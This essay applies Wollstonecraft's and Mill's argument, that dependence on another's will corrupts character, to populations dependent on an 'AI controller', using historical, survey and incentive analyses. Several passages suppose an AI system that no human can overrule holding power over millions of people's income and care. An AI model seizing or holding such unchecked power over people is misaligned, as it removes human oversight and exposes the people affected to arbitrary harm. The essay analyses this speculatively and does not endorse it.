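# Marital dependence and mass dependence on an AI controller: does the Wollstonecraft–Mill argument about character carry over?

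## How the argument from dependence to bad character works

Mary Wollstonecraft, in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), and John Stuart Mill, in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), argued that a wife's dependence on her husband's will damages her character. A married woman in their England depended on her husband's goodwill for her money, her home and access to her children. Pleasing him was therefore her surest way to get what she needed, and both philosophers thought that a life spent pleasing somebody makes a person sly and leaves them with poor judgment. A kind husband doesn't solve the problem, since his kindness gives her one more reason to work on his feelings. The character argument, put generally, is that living at another's discretion damages people's character, however kindly the other uses the power.

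The argument might also apply to dependence created by artificial intelligence (AI). A government, a company or a single ruler could use AI to control the income, housing or medical care of millions of people, and an AI system might one day hold such control itself. Those people would be dependent in the same sense as the wife, because another party could grant or withdraw their most important goods at will. It is harder to say whether they would also come to resemble the wives Wollstonecraft described, because her argument has several parts and some of them may apply only to marriage.

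### The five steps

Neither author laid the argument out formally. Taken apart, it runs like this:

1. A person's important goods depend on another's will.
2. Pleasing the other moves that will.
3. The other notices the person's efforts to please.
4. Pleasing pays better than competence or candour.
5. Conduct that a person repeats for years becomes character.

A wife might want her son to go to a good school. The money belongs to her husband (step 1). He spends more freely when he is pleased with her (step 2), and he dines with her every evening, so he notices whether she is trying to please him (step 3). She could argue that the school is worth the fees, or criticise his larger losses on horses last spring, but arguments annoy him and admiration doesn't, so she admires his judgment instead (step 4). After twenty years, she does this out of habit and has stopped forming judgments of her own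 (step 5).

The wife has a particular reason to flatter only if the first four steps all hold. If only the last step fails, she still flatters just as much, but as a performance she can drop when her husband leaves the room.

### What the law made her depend on

Mill gives the fuller account of step 1. Under English common law, any property a wife acquired, even by inheritance, immediately became her husband's. Their children were legally his alone. A wife who left could take neither her children nor her property, and her husband could force her to come back or could seize anything she earned. The courts granted a separation only for desertion or extreme cruelty. Rich fathers tried to protect their daughters by marriage settlements, but even the most favourable kind only ensured that the income was paid to the wife first. If her husband then took it from her by violence, he could not be punished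 or made to repay it.

A wife's inability to leave matters as much as her lack of property. Mill compared marriage with a business partnership, where a partner who dislikes the terms can withdraw. A wife who can leave with her own money needs her husband's favour much less.

Mill insisted that he was describing the wife's legal position, not how husbands generally behaved. He thought that many couples, probably a great majority in the higher classes, lived in the spirit of equality. But a husband could take back any concession at any time without warning. Since the law allowed the wife no rights of her own, he wrote, the measure of her rights was in practice "what she can contrive to get". This explains most of the link between step 1 and step 4, because a person who has no right to cite, only another's indulgence, has to contrive to get what she wants.

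### Cunning in place of understanding

Wollstonecraft started instead from the character she saw around her. In the fourth chapter of the *Vindication*, she examined what had degraded women. She argued that society had denied them understanding, which she defined as the power to draw general conclusions from particular observations, and had left them with an instinct refined into "wit and cunning". Cunning in this sense is intelligence used only to manage the people one depends on.

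According to the prevailing opinion, women could get power only through their "charms and weakness", so they had reason to cultivate weakness. Wollstonecraft described grown women clinging to a protector at the frown of an old cow or the jump of a mouse. She accepted that some of this fear was real, caused by being confined indoors with too little exercise. Some of it was pretended, but it still won them protection.

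Wollstonecraft explains the spread of such habits by incentives, much as an economist would. Everyone, she says, wants to be loved and respected for something, and most people take "the nearest road" to what they want. Men of the middle rank could rise only by ability, so they acquired it. The rich and women of fashion received attention from birth without earning it, so few of them tried to deserve more than they already had.

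Much of the evidence comes from comparisons. Neither Wollstonecraft nor Mill measured anything or compared dependent wives with independent ones, of whom there were very few. Wollstonecraft instead compared women with men in a similar situation. She quoted Adam Smith's portrait of the nobleman who perfects his bearing because his position requires nothing else of him, and said that it would fit women exactly. She also cited the courtiers of France, whose character had been formed by despotism. Nobody concluded from their vanity that they were not men. If men in such positions develop the same character as women, sex cannot be the cause.

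This argument is a strong answer to people who thought women frivolous by nature, but a weaker guide to which feature of the situation does the harm. Wollstonecraft treated the great nobleman and the courtier as one case. The nobleman depended on hardly anyone, and his trouble was that everything came to him without effort. The courtier lived by pleasing someone he depended on, so only he fits the five steps. The nobleman is more like the subjects of Mill's imaginary good despot, who provides for people so completely that they stop exerting themselves.

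Wollstonecraft's best example of the five steps is a girl whose parents have left her nothing and who lives in her brother's house. He is a good sort of man, but he treats his support as a favour, though as a child of the same parents she had an equal right to it. While she stays docile she is fairly comfortable. Then he marries. His wife resents seeing money go to the sister but is afraid to oppose his affection openly, so she works on him with tears and caresses until he sends the sister away. The two women depend on one man's goodwill and compete for it, and the better placed one wins, though he is no tyrant. Wollstonecraft said she had seen this happen again and again, and that either woman might have acted the same in the other's place. She thought a better education would have taught the wife not to want affection that made her husband neglect his duties, and might have let the sister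 earn her own living.

Mill argued that dependence also damaged a wife's judgment, because it developed her skill in handling her husband but not her understanding of other matters. She could gain influence by having no will but his, or persuading him that she had none, and by making it her life's business "to work upon his sentiments". She could then influence matters she had never learned to judge. Mill wrote that she neither knew nor cared which side was right in politics, but she knew what would bring in money or invitations, a title for her husband or a post for her son.

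Wollstonecraft and Mill argue least for step 5. Wollstonecraft held that faculties grow with use and wither without it, and she noticed that children's artless graces become "studied airs" in adults. Both points are plausible, but they don't rule out a wife who flatters her husband while privately thinking for herself. Mill's aside about a wife persuading her husband that she has no will seems to concede that such wives existed. How much a long performance changes the performer's character is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends a good deal on the age at which the performance begins.

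### Domination is a separate claim

Writers on dependence often conflate three claims: that the wife lives under domination, that her character suffers, and that her husband's character suffers too because nobody checks him. Each needs its own support. The first claim is about the wife's status, and it can be true where both claims about character are false.

The standard modern definition of domination comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. According to *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Pettit held in 1997 that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain of the other's choices. Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". This report uses a definition close to the later one: domination is being subject to a power to interfere that one cannot effectively contest, whether or not anyone uses it. A husband's good conscience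 therefore does not end his domination of his wife, because she has no control over his conscience.

*Does a Mugger Dominate?* raises an objection to this definition. A mugger can interfere with a passer-by, and does, on no authority but his own. If that is enough for domination, the concept is far too broad, but if it isn't, the definition seems to go back to counting actual interference. This is a real difficulty for the theory of freedom, but it does little harm to the character argument. That argument concerns people who control another's goods for years, long enough for the habit of pleasing them to shape the dependent's character, and a mugging is too brief to have that effect.

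One of Mill's examples separates domination from the need to please. He noted that before a wife could obtain legal protection for her earnings, a husband she had perhaps not seen for twenty years could return one day and take everything. During those years she was as fully under his domination as any wife in England, yet she had nobody to please. She earned her own living and made her own decisions. The threat may have troubled her, but it gave her no practice in flattery. Her deference did not spoil her husband either, because he was not there to receive it.

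Flattery can also harm the character of someone who is not dominated. A salesman with three job offers, for example, may still flatter his manager out of ambition, and may be the worse for it.

Scholars of Wollstonecraft tie independence closely to virtue. Reuter, in *Mary Wollstonecraft*, names Lena Halldenius, Alan Coffee and Sandrine Bergès as the influential defenders of a republican reading of her work, which places it in an old tradition of political thought that defines freedom as liberty from arbitrary power, whether a king's or a husband's. Coffee (2018), in *Independence as Relational Freedom*, finds in Wollstonecraft a freedom made up of independence, equality and virtue, each of which depends causally on the others. A wife who relies on her husband for money cannot risk displeasing him, so she loses her independence in matters that have nothing to do with money. The powerless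 are in no position to think high-mindedly and must take what benefit they can by whatever means, while the powerful defend their advantage. Coffee borrows an image from Madame Roland, a figure of the French Revolution, to describe this corruption as spreading like rust.

On Coffee's reading, dependence leads to bad character causally rather than by definition, so the link can fail in a particular case. A dependant could therefore have an excellent character, and anyone who applies the argument to a new setting has to check that the causes are present there.

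Halldenius (2017), in *Mary Wollstonecraft and Freedom as Independence*, locates the connection in two kinds of independence that she considers analytically distinct but heavily interdependent in life. One is independence from other people and from the law and institutions of society, and the other is an inner, intellectual independence. Philosophers had long treated inner freedom as a matter of the will alone, but Wollstonecraft made it depend on political conditions. Coffee similarly distinguishes civil independence from independence of mind, and thinks Wollstonecraft saw the loss of independence of mind as the graver threat to women, because rights do little for someone whose mind others control. In these terms, the character argument is that people who lose their outer independence for long enough lose their inner independence too.

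Wollstonecraft accepted some kinds of reliance on others. Coffee (2024), in *Mary Wollstonecraft and Richard Price*, traces her hostility to dependence to her time as a paid lady's companion and to a letter she wrote at twenty-two, which urged a friend to struggle with any obstacle before accepting dependence. By 1792 she was calling independence "the basis of every virtue". But she also thought that children could gain from depending on servants whose authority served the children's good and had strict limits. The companion's position was different because her employer had no need to consider her interests. Coffee's earlier paper applies the same idea to the welfare state. An elderly person with a legal right to a pension remains independent because she is entitled to the money and owes nobody gratitude for it.

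This narrows the question about AI considerably. Someone who receives a pension through an AI system is a dependant in the relevant sense if an operator can stop her payments without giving a reason, but not if she can enforce the pension rules in court, however much she relies on the system.

Mill and Pettit disagree about freedom, so Pettit's concept cannot simply be read into Mill. Beaumont explains in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination* that Mill thought coercion can reduce a person's freedom of choice even when it involves no domination, while Pettit takes his own account of freedom to refute this. Beaumont sides with Mill on part of the dispute. The character argument doesn't depend on who is right about freedom, because it requires only that one person controls another's goods at will.

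### When pleasing pays

Ingratiation is conduct meant to win favour by pleasing whoever holds power, and it includes flattery, feigned agreement and displays of affection. It is worth a dependant's while when

p × b × V > c

Here p is the chance that the power-holder notices the effort, and b is how much the effort raises the chance of a favour if it is noticed. V is the favour's value to the dependant, and c is the burden of making the effort.

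The example of the wife and the school can be worked through with invented numbers. Her husband sits across the table, so p = 1. If she is charming, the chance that he pays the fees rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so b = 0.2. The schooling is worth 1,000 to her, in any unit, and an evening of charm costs her 20. The left side is 1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, which exceeds the cost of 20.

Because the margin is ten to one, charm would still be just worth the effort if b fell to 0.02 with the other figures fixed, or if he instead overlooked nine efforts in ten.

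The steps correspond fairly closely to the symbols. V is large because of step 1, b measures the husband's responsiveness (step 2), and p is step 3. Step 4 requires more than the inequality, because pleasing him has to beat the alternatives as well as cover its cost. Suppose the wife instead keeps excellent household accounts. He sees them but cares little, so b is only 0.05. She gains 50 from work that costs her 100, a net loss of 50. If she tells him frankly that his latest investment is foolish, this takes no effort but lowers the chance of the fees by 0.1, an expected loss of 100. Charm nets her 180. With a husband who valued good accounts or honest advice, the ranking could reverse, and she would then have good reason to practise those instead. Step 5 does not appear in the formula.

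Mill doubted that b was large. He wrote that mere blandishments have very little effect on the general tendencies of a husband's power. They work while the wife is young and the charm is new, and on many men they hardly work at any time. For such a husband b might be 0.01, and the calculation gives 10 against a cost of 20. Mill thought the things that really softened husbands were affection that grew over the years, a shared interest in the children, the wife's importance to her husband's daily comfort, and the influence that people acquire over anyone they live close to. He considered this last influence often excessive. So Mill supports step 2 less fully than his remark about working on a husband's sentiments suggests. His version of the argument relies on a large V. When one man controls nearly everything a woman has, even a faint chance of moving him is worth some trouble.

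Mill also noted that a wife could get her way without flattery, by making her husband's life unpleasant until he gave in. He called this the power of the scold. He thought it worked best against the gentlest husbands, and that the women readiest to use it were those who would have made the worst use of power if they had held it. Dependence can evidently damage character even if the dependant never flatters anyone.

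The inequality describes an incentive, but people also act from habit, fear and love. It omits upbringing, which for Wollstonecraft was a large part of the explanation. Girls who had learned only to please did so long before they had a husband whose favour they could seek, and they would continue after it stopped benefiting them. The inequality accounts for fear only in part, because V can include the value of avoiding punishment, but frightened people also placate those whom placating has never moved. It fits sincere love least well. A loving wife may do everything a calculating one does, without finding it a burden or seeking any favour, and it would be perverse to call this a defect of character. Even so, Mill gave a reason not to separate love from power entirely. He observed that the most devoted gratitude people seem capable of goes to those who could crush them and choose not to.

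### From the household to the state

Mill himself gave a reason to extend the argument beyond the home. He wrote that "not a word can be said for despotism in the family" that could not equally be said for political despotism. When defenders of marriage law pointed to the many kind husbands, Mill replied that most absolute kings did not enjoy their subjects' groans either. He thought Louis XVI's despotism was milder than Caligula's but still bad enough to justify the French Revolution.

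Mill was arguing from the state to the household. His readers already rejected absolute monarchy, and he wanted them to see that their excuses for husbands' power could also have been used to defend kings. The parallel concerns how people defend unchecked power, and it easily extends the claim about domination from one case to the other. It does not establish that a king's subjects acquire the faults of a dependent wife, because a peasant who never meets the king has no chance to charm him.

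Wollstonecraft's courtiers are a closer example, since they were political dependants who pleased a ruler for a living and were shaped by doing so. She went further and claimed that Louis XIV, by an "artful chain of despotism", gave the people at large an individual interest in respecting his station and supporting his power. Such a chain would spread the incentive to please well beyond Versailles, because each person would look to the favour of someone a little higher up. But she asserted this in a sentence and did not show that villagers had acquired the manners of the court.

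According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Roman republican tradition called domination by the state *imperium* and domination by private parties *dominium*. AI could produce either, or a mixture.

An AI controller is whoever holds power over many people through AI. It might be one person, such as a head of government whose police and welfare offices run on systems that obey only him. Such a ruler has vanity and moods, but he can notice only a limited number of people each day. It might be a small group, in which case pleasing one member could offend another. It might be a company, which mostly wants revenue, though customers who can leave without serious loss are not its dependants. It might be a state, which acts through offices and rules that outlast the people who staff them. Or it might be an AI system that no human can overrule. Such a system could attend to every person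 at once, but whether pleasing it would change anything depends on what its training has produced, which is hard to predict from human vanity.

The position of a wife differs from that of an AI controller's subject in four ways, which affect different steps of the argument. The first is intimacy. It matters to step 2 because a husband usually wants affection as well as obedience, whereas showing affection gains a subject nothing if the ruler wants only obedience. It also matters to step 5, since a wife practises pleasing her husband daily and a subject may deal with the ruler once a year. The second difference is the number of subjects, which weakens step 3 because one person cannot notice the efforts of ten million, so p falls towards zero. Third, the controller may be unmoved by flattery. Step 2 then fails, because when b is zero no favour is large enough to make the effort worthwhile.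 Fourth, AI systems may stand between the controller and the people, which complicates steps 3 and 4. These systems could notice everyone, but they may reward a good score rather than charm. People would then shape their conduct to the score, which is strategic adaptation and need not involve any wish to please.

None of the four affects step 1. If a single company can stop the incomes of ten million people at will, it dominates them even if nobody at the company has heard of any of them. Mill also worried that judgment and initiative decline in people whose efforts have no effect on how others govern them, and this worry applies even if those people don't have to please anyone.

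## Intimacy and affection between husband and wife

Mill thought that wives differed from every other subject class. In the first chapter of *The Subjection of Women*, he wrote that the masters of all other slaves keep order through fear, either of themselves or of divine punishment. But men, he argued, want women's "sentiments" as well as their obedience. All but the most brutish would like the woman closest to them to serve willingly, and to be a favourite as well as a slave. Fear cannot produce this willingness, so men turned to education. Girls learned from their earliest years that a woman's duty and nature were to live for others and to have no life except in her affections.

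In the second chapter, Mill adds that a wife is never off duty, whereas most slaves have a fixed task, as a soldier does. When they finish it, they have some time of their own and a family life that the master rarely enters. His example was Uncle Tom, the hero of Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel about American slavery, who has his own cabin under his first owner. This is a rosy view of slavery, since that owner sells Tom to pay a debt, but the contrast only requires that slaves have some hours when nobody they need to please is watching.

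These two passages are the strongest evidence in the text against extending the character argument to an AI controller. A husband wants affection, is there to notice whether his wife shows it, and gives her no time off from showing it, so steps 2, 3 and 5 rely on intimacy. A distant ruler may want only compliance. Suppose a head of government pays everyone's income through an AI system and cuts off anyone who joins a protest. A woman who stays at home on the day of the march gets her money whether she loves or hates the ruler, and she has the rest of the month to herself. Her position is much closer to that of the slave in the cabin than to that of the wife. Mill thought slavery an abomination, but these passages don't suggest that it gave field hands the manners of a favourite.

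Mill made an exception for a slave "immediately attached to the master's person", such as a valet. So closeness to the master matters more than marriage itself. The argument therefore applies to a ruler's household and staff, but not to his millions of subjects.

Other masters, though, probably want more than obedience. In *Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, Mill had examined the theory, popular with people who missed an older England, that the rich should think for the poor and guide them like children, and that the poor should repay them with "labour and attachment". He noted that people applied the same theory to men and women. He also thought that no ruling class had ever done its part, since the powerful had generally despised those who worked for them. But people who do very little for others may still want their love in return.

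Some dictators have wanted mass gratitude, or at least the display of it. Brooks, in *Thank You, Comrade Stalin!*, describes a Soviet public culture in which citizens owed the leader thanks for the "gifts" of goods and services. *Greatly Obliged*, the Moscow Times' review of the book, quotes letters from the newspaper *Pravda*. In 1936 the women who worked at the Bolshoi Theatre thanked "our own Josef Vissarionovich" for the respect and love that women received in the Soviet Union. A collective farmer asked what more she could give the homeland in return for her training. According to the review, citizens were under intense pressure to show their gratitude by demanding less and sacrificing more.

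Letters in *Pravda* are good evidence of what the regime wanted people to write but poor evidence of what they felt, which can be very different. In *Ambiguities of Domination*, Wedeen studied the cult of Hafez al-Assad, who ruled Syria for thirty years and whom official rhetoric praised as, among other things, the country's "premier pharmacist". Most Syrians did not believe this, and neither did the people who wrote it. In *Acting 'As If'*, Wedeen (2003) argues that the regime cared little whether citizens believed the rhetoric, and that it gained power by making them act as if they revered Assad. Citizens could also turn the cult's symbols against him.

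Assad therefore got millions of people to put on a performance much like the flattering wife's, although he cared little about what they felt. The Syrians who took part apparently kept their own opinions, which counts against the idea that years of pretence always destroy judgment. Wollstonecraft would still have objected to the pretence. A head of government who ruled through AI could want displays of devotion for Assad's reasons or for Stalin's. A company would have less use for them unless they brought in revenue.

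### How closeness restrains a husband

Intimacy also protects a wife. The four things that Mill thought softened husbands all come from sharing a life with their wives, which raises the question of whether an AI controller and a population could have anything similar.

The first is affection, which grows with time if the man is capable of it and the two characters suit each other. No human ruler can develop it for each of ten million people. He may love his people as a whole, and that is worth something, but rulers have often sacrificed a great many individuals for the sake of a people they loved. Developers might train an AI system to care about everyone it deals with from the start, without years of shared life. But this concern would last only as long as nobody retrained the system, and people would find it hard to check, whereas a wife of twenty years has a fair idea of how her husband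 feels about her.

Husband and wife also share an interest in their children and, within limits, in the family's dealings with outsiders. A head of government has a little of this in common with his subjects, since his children may grow up in the country he rules and an invasion would threaten him too. A company's owners may have less in common with the people it affects, because they may live on another continent. An AI system has no children, and although it needs power stations as much as people do, it doesn't need the electricity to reach anyone's home.

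A wife also matters to her husband's daily comfort, so even a selfish man has reason to look after her. Mill thought that in a man with any feeling for others, this lays the foundation for caring about her for her own sake. Rulers have had a cruder version of the same motive, because their revenue and soldiers came from the population. This motive protects individuals badly, since a ruler who needs taxpayers doesn't need any particular one. A controller who no longer needed people's work would lose even this motive.

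Mill's last cause is the influence that people gain over anyone they live close to, partly by asking for things and partly because feelings are catching. A ruler's family, his ministers and perhaps the engineers who maintained the system would have this influence over him if he governed through AI. The rest of the population would not, and could be worse off because others did. Mill gives the example of a Sultan's favourite slave, who tyrannises over slaves of her own. An AI system that talks to millions of people every day is in a sense close to all of them, but one that processes benefit claims may have no authority to act on a hardship that falls outside the rules, however often people describe it.

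On the whole, a population would have weak versions of these protections or none. Yet closeness also exposes a wife to harms that a distant subject escapes. Mill observed that even very ordinary men save their sulks and violence for people who cannot resist them, and a husband always has such a person in the house. In the first chapter, he added that people most want power over those nearest to them, whose independence is most likely to get in their way. A ruler has little reason to care what a family three hundred miles away eats for dinner. Distance removes petty tyranny as well as tenderness, and leaves mostly indifference. An indifferent ruler can still do enormous harm. He might halve the food supply of a province whose people he never meets in order to balance a budget.

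The loss of this restraint affects the motive for charm as well as people's welfare. In the school fees example, the wife's effort was 20, the effectiveness of charm (b) was 0.2 and the value at stake (V) was 1,000. Suppose that displays of affection are a hundred times less effective with a distant ruler, so that b is 0.002, and assume for the moment that he notices them. Charm is then worth the same effort only if the value at stake exceeds 20 ÷ 0.002 = 10,000, or ten times the value of the schooling. A husband would rarely put so much at risk. A ruler with nothing to restrain him might, because he could stop a family's food and medicine too. Frightened people may therefore decide that charm is worth the effort even if it is very unlikely to work.

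### The young plebeian and the patrician

Mill came close to stating what another relationship would need to have the same effects as marriage. He imagined a Rome in which every young plebeian (commoner) aimed in life to win the personal favour of some patrician (hereditary noble). The prize was to live in the patrician's house and have a share of his affections, and the most gifted and ambitious could expect the best prizes. Once they had won, "a wall of brass" shut them off from every interest that did not centre on him, and from all feelings and desires except those he shared or taught them. Mill suggested that plebeians and patricians would now seem as different as men and women do, and that nearly everyone would believe nature had made them so.

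The purpose of the example was to show that the supposed nature of women proved nothing, since the same treatment would have produced the same nature in anybody. But it also supplies a list of conditions:

- Personal favour is the great prize in life.
- Upbringing prepares people to seek it.
- Something closes off their other interests.

Sexual attraction is not on the list, although a few lines earlier Mill named it as one of the reasons girls grew up to please men. The plebeians in his example would grow up to please patricians without sexual attraction or marriage law.

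Mill's example of plebeians seeking a patrician's favour still involves intimacy, because the prize is a place in the patrician's home. That limits what the example can prove about a ruler whom hardly anyone meets. But most of the effect on character comes before anyone wins the prize. A plebeian who tried and failed would have had the same childhood as one who succeeded. The prospect of intimacy with the powerful could therefore shape the character of many people who never attain it, provided they think they have a reasonable chance. One vacancy a year at the palace would hardly change how ten million families bring up their children, but making every good job depend on favour probably would.

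Two imaginary countries are each ruled by one person through AI systems. In the first, every adult receives the same income and the ruler has no posts or honours to hand out. He can stop anyone's income at will, so he dominates them all, but nobody gains anything extra by pleasing him, and parents have no reason to train a child to seek his favour. People sing in choirs, argue about football and look after their mothers. In the second country, the ruler gives university places, flats and jobs to families who have pleased him. Schools teach children to write him affectionate letters, and he has closed the churches, clubs and private firms where people might have succeeded without him. Mill's conditions hold fairly well in the second country and hardly at all in the first, though both could use the same technology.

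The last condition is the one an AI controller is least likely to meet by accident. People who no longer had to work would have far more free hours than the slaves in Mill's comparison, who themselves had more than the wives. Closing off all those hours would take a deliberate effort, or perhaps a companion system in every home under the ruler's control.

Mill put all this as two rhetorical questions and gave no example of it happening. Such an upbringing would plausibly have a large effect, but the three conditions may not all be necessary. A milder version of one or two of them might cause some of the harm.

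### Attachment to rulers whom people never meet

People may love a ruler who does not ask for it. Mill noticed that devotion is often strongest under the worst institutions. Slaves in Greece and Rome died under torture rather than betray their masters. In the Roman civil wars, when the winning side published lists of people to kill, wives and slaves were heroically faithful, while sons commonly turned traitor. Dependence alone cannot explain this difference, because sons were also in their father's legal power, though they could also expect to inherit.

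Those wives and slaves knew the men they died for. But Mill's explanation was that people feel the deepest gratitude toward someone who could crush them and refrains, and that does not require knowing him personally. Mill suspected that much religious devotion was gratitude of this kind, and remarked that people thank Heaven more warmly when they think of others to whom God has been less merciful. If he was right, people need only believe that the power exists and that its holder is sparing them. A ruler who cut off one town's income might therefore be loved more in the next town. Religion is an imperfect example of gratitude toward a distant power, however, because many believers experience God as closer to them than any human being.

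In *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill gave a related explanation, which he applied equally to kings and subjects, rich and poor, and men and women. He argued that people attach themselves most strongly to whatever protects them from an evil they dread, and he expected such feelings to fade once the law protected everyone. He thought that by his own day the so-called protectors were the people others most needed protection from, and that a protector nobody needs provokes the opposite of loyalty. An AI controller could provoke either attachment or resentment. If machines did nearly all paid work and people depended on a state's payments for food, they might love the state for keeping them from hunger, or resent whoever had left them with no other income.

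Modern psychology offers some support for the link between danger and attachment. The psychiatrist John Bowlby proposed that threat makes people seek out the people who matter most to them, and *An Attachment Perspective on Favorite Media Figures* extends his theory to celebrities and fictional characters. Psychologists call such one-sided bonds parasocial relationships. According to *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs* (2024), these bonds can influence how people vote, and the death of the admired figure can cause grief. They have an advantage over friendship, because the figure can never reject or betray the admirer. A bond with an AI controller would lack this advantage, since the controller could cut off the admirer's income.

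Many people feel such a bond with politicians. In the summer of 2024, Campus and colleagues (2026) asked 7,161 adults in seven European countries whether they felt close to any political leader. Those who said yes rated from 0 to 10 the statements that they loved the leader like a friend and that unfair criticism of the leader felt almost like criticism of themselves. People with a combined score of at least 5 out of 10 were classed as fans, and those with at least 8 as strong fans. On this measure, 24% of adults were fans and 11% were strong fans. Fans made up 39% of adults in Poland but only 9% in Germany.

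The lower threshold is generous, because someone who took criticism of the leader very personally could reach it without loving the leader at all, though nobody could become a strong fan that way. About a third of fans included among their three main reasons that the leader was the only one who could save the country, which is close to Mill's idea of a protector. More of them mentioned competence or shared ideas. The leaders were not wholly remote either, since 61% of fans had seen or heard theirs at a public event. More importantly, an elected politician usually cannot stop a fan's income at will, and one in opposition is even less able to. The survey is good evidence that people become attached to leaders they do not know, but it provides little evidence about dependants.

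Russia under Vladimir Putin is closer to the case in question. Greene and Robertson (2020), in *Affect and Autocracy*, used a survey of the same people shortly before and after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. They gave some of the figures in *Putin and the Passions*, in The Moscow Times. Between October 2013 and July 2014, the share who said they were proud of Putin rose from 15% to 37%, the share who said he made them hopeful rose from 22% to 44%, and trust rose from 25% to 46%. Some respondents may have been afraid to answer honestly, but Greene and Robertson put the effect of such fear on Putin's ratings at no more than a few per cent, so the feeling appears to have been mostly real. It came from a shared national event rather than from a change in how far Russians depended on Putin, which was presumably about the same in July as in October.

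Depending on an authority can itself make people trust and defer to it more, according to van der Toorn's *The legitimation of inequality*, which summarises two sets of studies. In the first set, field studies in educational, political and legal settings found that people who depended more on an authority also trusted it more and deferred to it more. In two experiments that varied how much participants depended on an authority, those who depended on it heavily were readier to agree to additional requests. They also judged their outcomes more favourably, although both groups had identical outcomes. In the second set, *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification* (van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues, 2015) reports that American employees who relied more on their job for money were more inclined to see their supervisor's authority as legitimate. Here the causation could run the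 other way, because people who respect their supervisor may settle into a job and come to rely on it. The experiments are less open to this objection because the researchers controlled how dependent participants were. But they concern trust and deference, which fall well short of love, and a short experiment can't show the effects of lifelong dependence.

Love for a distant figure can also draw people towards each other, which marriage did not do for Victorian wives. *How shared suffering bonded Britons witnessing the Queen's funeral* (2024) found that people who felt stronger emotion at the funeral of Elizabeth II also felt more at one with the British public. A wife in Mill's account, by contrast, was closer to her husband than to any of the other women in her position, and could not easily combine with them. The mourners also did not depend on the Queen for their living, so their feeling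 had some other source.

People can therefore become attached to someone with whom they have no contact, but this attachment gives them no practice in ingratiation. A pensioner in Omsk who is proud of Putin does not get a larger pension for it, and he will never know about her pride if she keeps it to herself.

### Whether sincere love is a corruption

People who came to love an AI controller sincerely would not obviously have worse characters for it. Wollstonecraft complained of cunning and pretended weakness, but sincere love involves no pretence. Gratitude for good treatment is normally a virtue. Children love the parents they depend on for everything, and patients are grateful to surgeons on whom their lives depended. Mill accepted that there could be "great affection" under the absolute government of a good man, but he objected that laws must also provide for bad men. It is also condescending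 to tell a contented citizen that her love is only a symptom of her position, a claim she has no way to disprove.

The best reply is that people give those with unchecked power credit for things that deserve none. Nobody thanks a neighbour for not burning their house down. A woman who adores a ruler because he could stop her pension and doesn't has mistaken the absence of a wrong for a gift. The mistake spreads to other judgments. When van der Toorn's participants depended on the person in charge, they judged identical outcomes more favourably. Greene and Robertson's respondents reported in July 2014 that the economy had improved and corruption had fallen since the previous year, and neither was true. Mill thought men had done everything they could to enslave women's minds. If he was right, the wife's sincerity doesn't justify her husband's power, because it is what men were trying to produce.

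This reply is convincing about judgment but less so about love. The grateful pensioner overrates the ruler and no longer sees what he owes her, but a person can love somebody without making either mistake. One test is whether the affection would survive independence. Many wives would stay and be just as fond of their husbands if they had their own property and the right to leave. Mill was counting on this, since he wanted marriage to be a school of "living together in love" between equals. The same test for a ruler would be whether people still admired him once a court could enforce their claims against him. Emigrants who no longer need his favour come closest to being in that position, although people who leave are more likely to have disliked him in the first place.

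Unlike a ruler's subject, a wife also has a safeguard against illusion, because she sees her husband every day, including when he is tired, unfair or wrong. Her affection has to survive what she knows about him. People who love a distant ruler know mainly what they have read or watched. Most Russians, for example, got most of their news from state-controlled television, which by some accounts nearly doubled its news coverage after the annexation of Crimea.

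## One dependant or millions

A husband has only one wife to notice. Suppose a head of government rules 50 million people and personally reads 5,000 of their petitions a year. If everyone sends one petition a year and he picks which to read at random, the chance that he reads any particular one is 5,000 ÷ 50,000,000, so p = 0.0001. With the other figures from the school fees example (b = 0.2, V = 1,000 and an effort of 20), a flattering petition has an expected return of 0.0001 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 0.02, a thousandth of the effort it takes. Someone who wrote every year for fifty years would have about one chance in 200 of having a petition read.

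Nearly everyone would therefore waste their time by flattering this ruler, even if he is as vain as any husband and generous to the people whose letters he reads. With these figures, the favour would have to be worth 1,000,000, a thousand times as much as the schooling. A few people might have that much at stake, and a mother whose son is awaiting execution may well think she does. Some flattery also takes very little effort. Anyone can head a form with a line about the ruler's wisdom, and if that takes an effort of only 0.01, a return of 0.02 justifies it. But writing one such line a year is too little practice to form anybody's character.

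### The local official

The ruler needs people to run the country for him, and they are much easier to reach than he is. Suppose a local official decides which of 500 people get better flats, and he notices half of their attempts to please him, so p = 0.5. If nothing else changes, the return is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 100, for the same effort of 20. So a woman has good reason to ask after the official's grandchildren, even if trying to please the ruler would waste her time.

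A country of 50 million would need 100,000 such officials. Each of them has a superior too, who may supervise only thirty people and so notices even more of what they do. Wollstonecraft thought Louis XIV had built roughly this kind of chain. With numbers like these, nobody in it would need the king's attention, because everyone could get the attention of somebody a little higher up.

The chain depends on the official having discretion. If he has to offer each flat to whoever has waited longest, and applicants can check the list, then b is close to zero and charm achieves almost nothing, however well he knows them all. Two countries with the same ruler and the same number of officials could therefore have very different amounts of flattery.

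Even an official with wide discretion has much less power over a woman than a husband does. He controls her flat but not her children or her wages, and she may see him only three times a year. She can be charming for twenty minutes and then go home. If other officials have similar discretion over her clinic, her work permit and her son's school place, she has to spend more hours being charming, though still far fewer than in a marriage. In one respect her position is worse than a wife's, because many of the other 499 people may want the same flat.

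### Competition among flatterers

A Victorian wife had no rival for the position of wife, although Wollstonecraft's story of the dependent sister shows that she might have rivals for her husband's money. Competition matters much more when many people want favours from one person. Suppose ten officials want the same governorship, which is worth 1,000 to each. If nobody flatters the ruler, each has a chance of 0.1, worth 100. An official who flatters him while the others don't might raise his chance to 0.3, a gain of 200 for an effort of 20. If the other nine copy him, everyone is back at 0.1, but the effort of flattery reduces the value of that chance from 100 to 80. An official who then stopped alone would do worse still, because he would look disloyal and his chance might fall to 0.02, worth only 20. Anyone who still wants an advantage has to praise the ruler more extravagantly than the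 rest.

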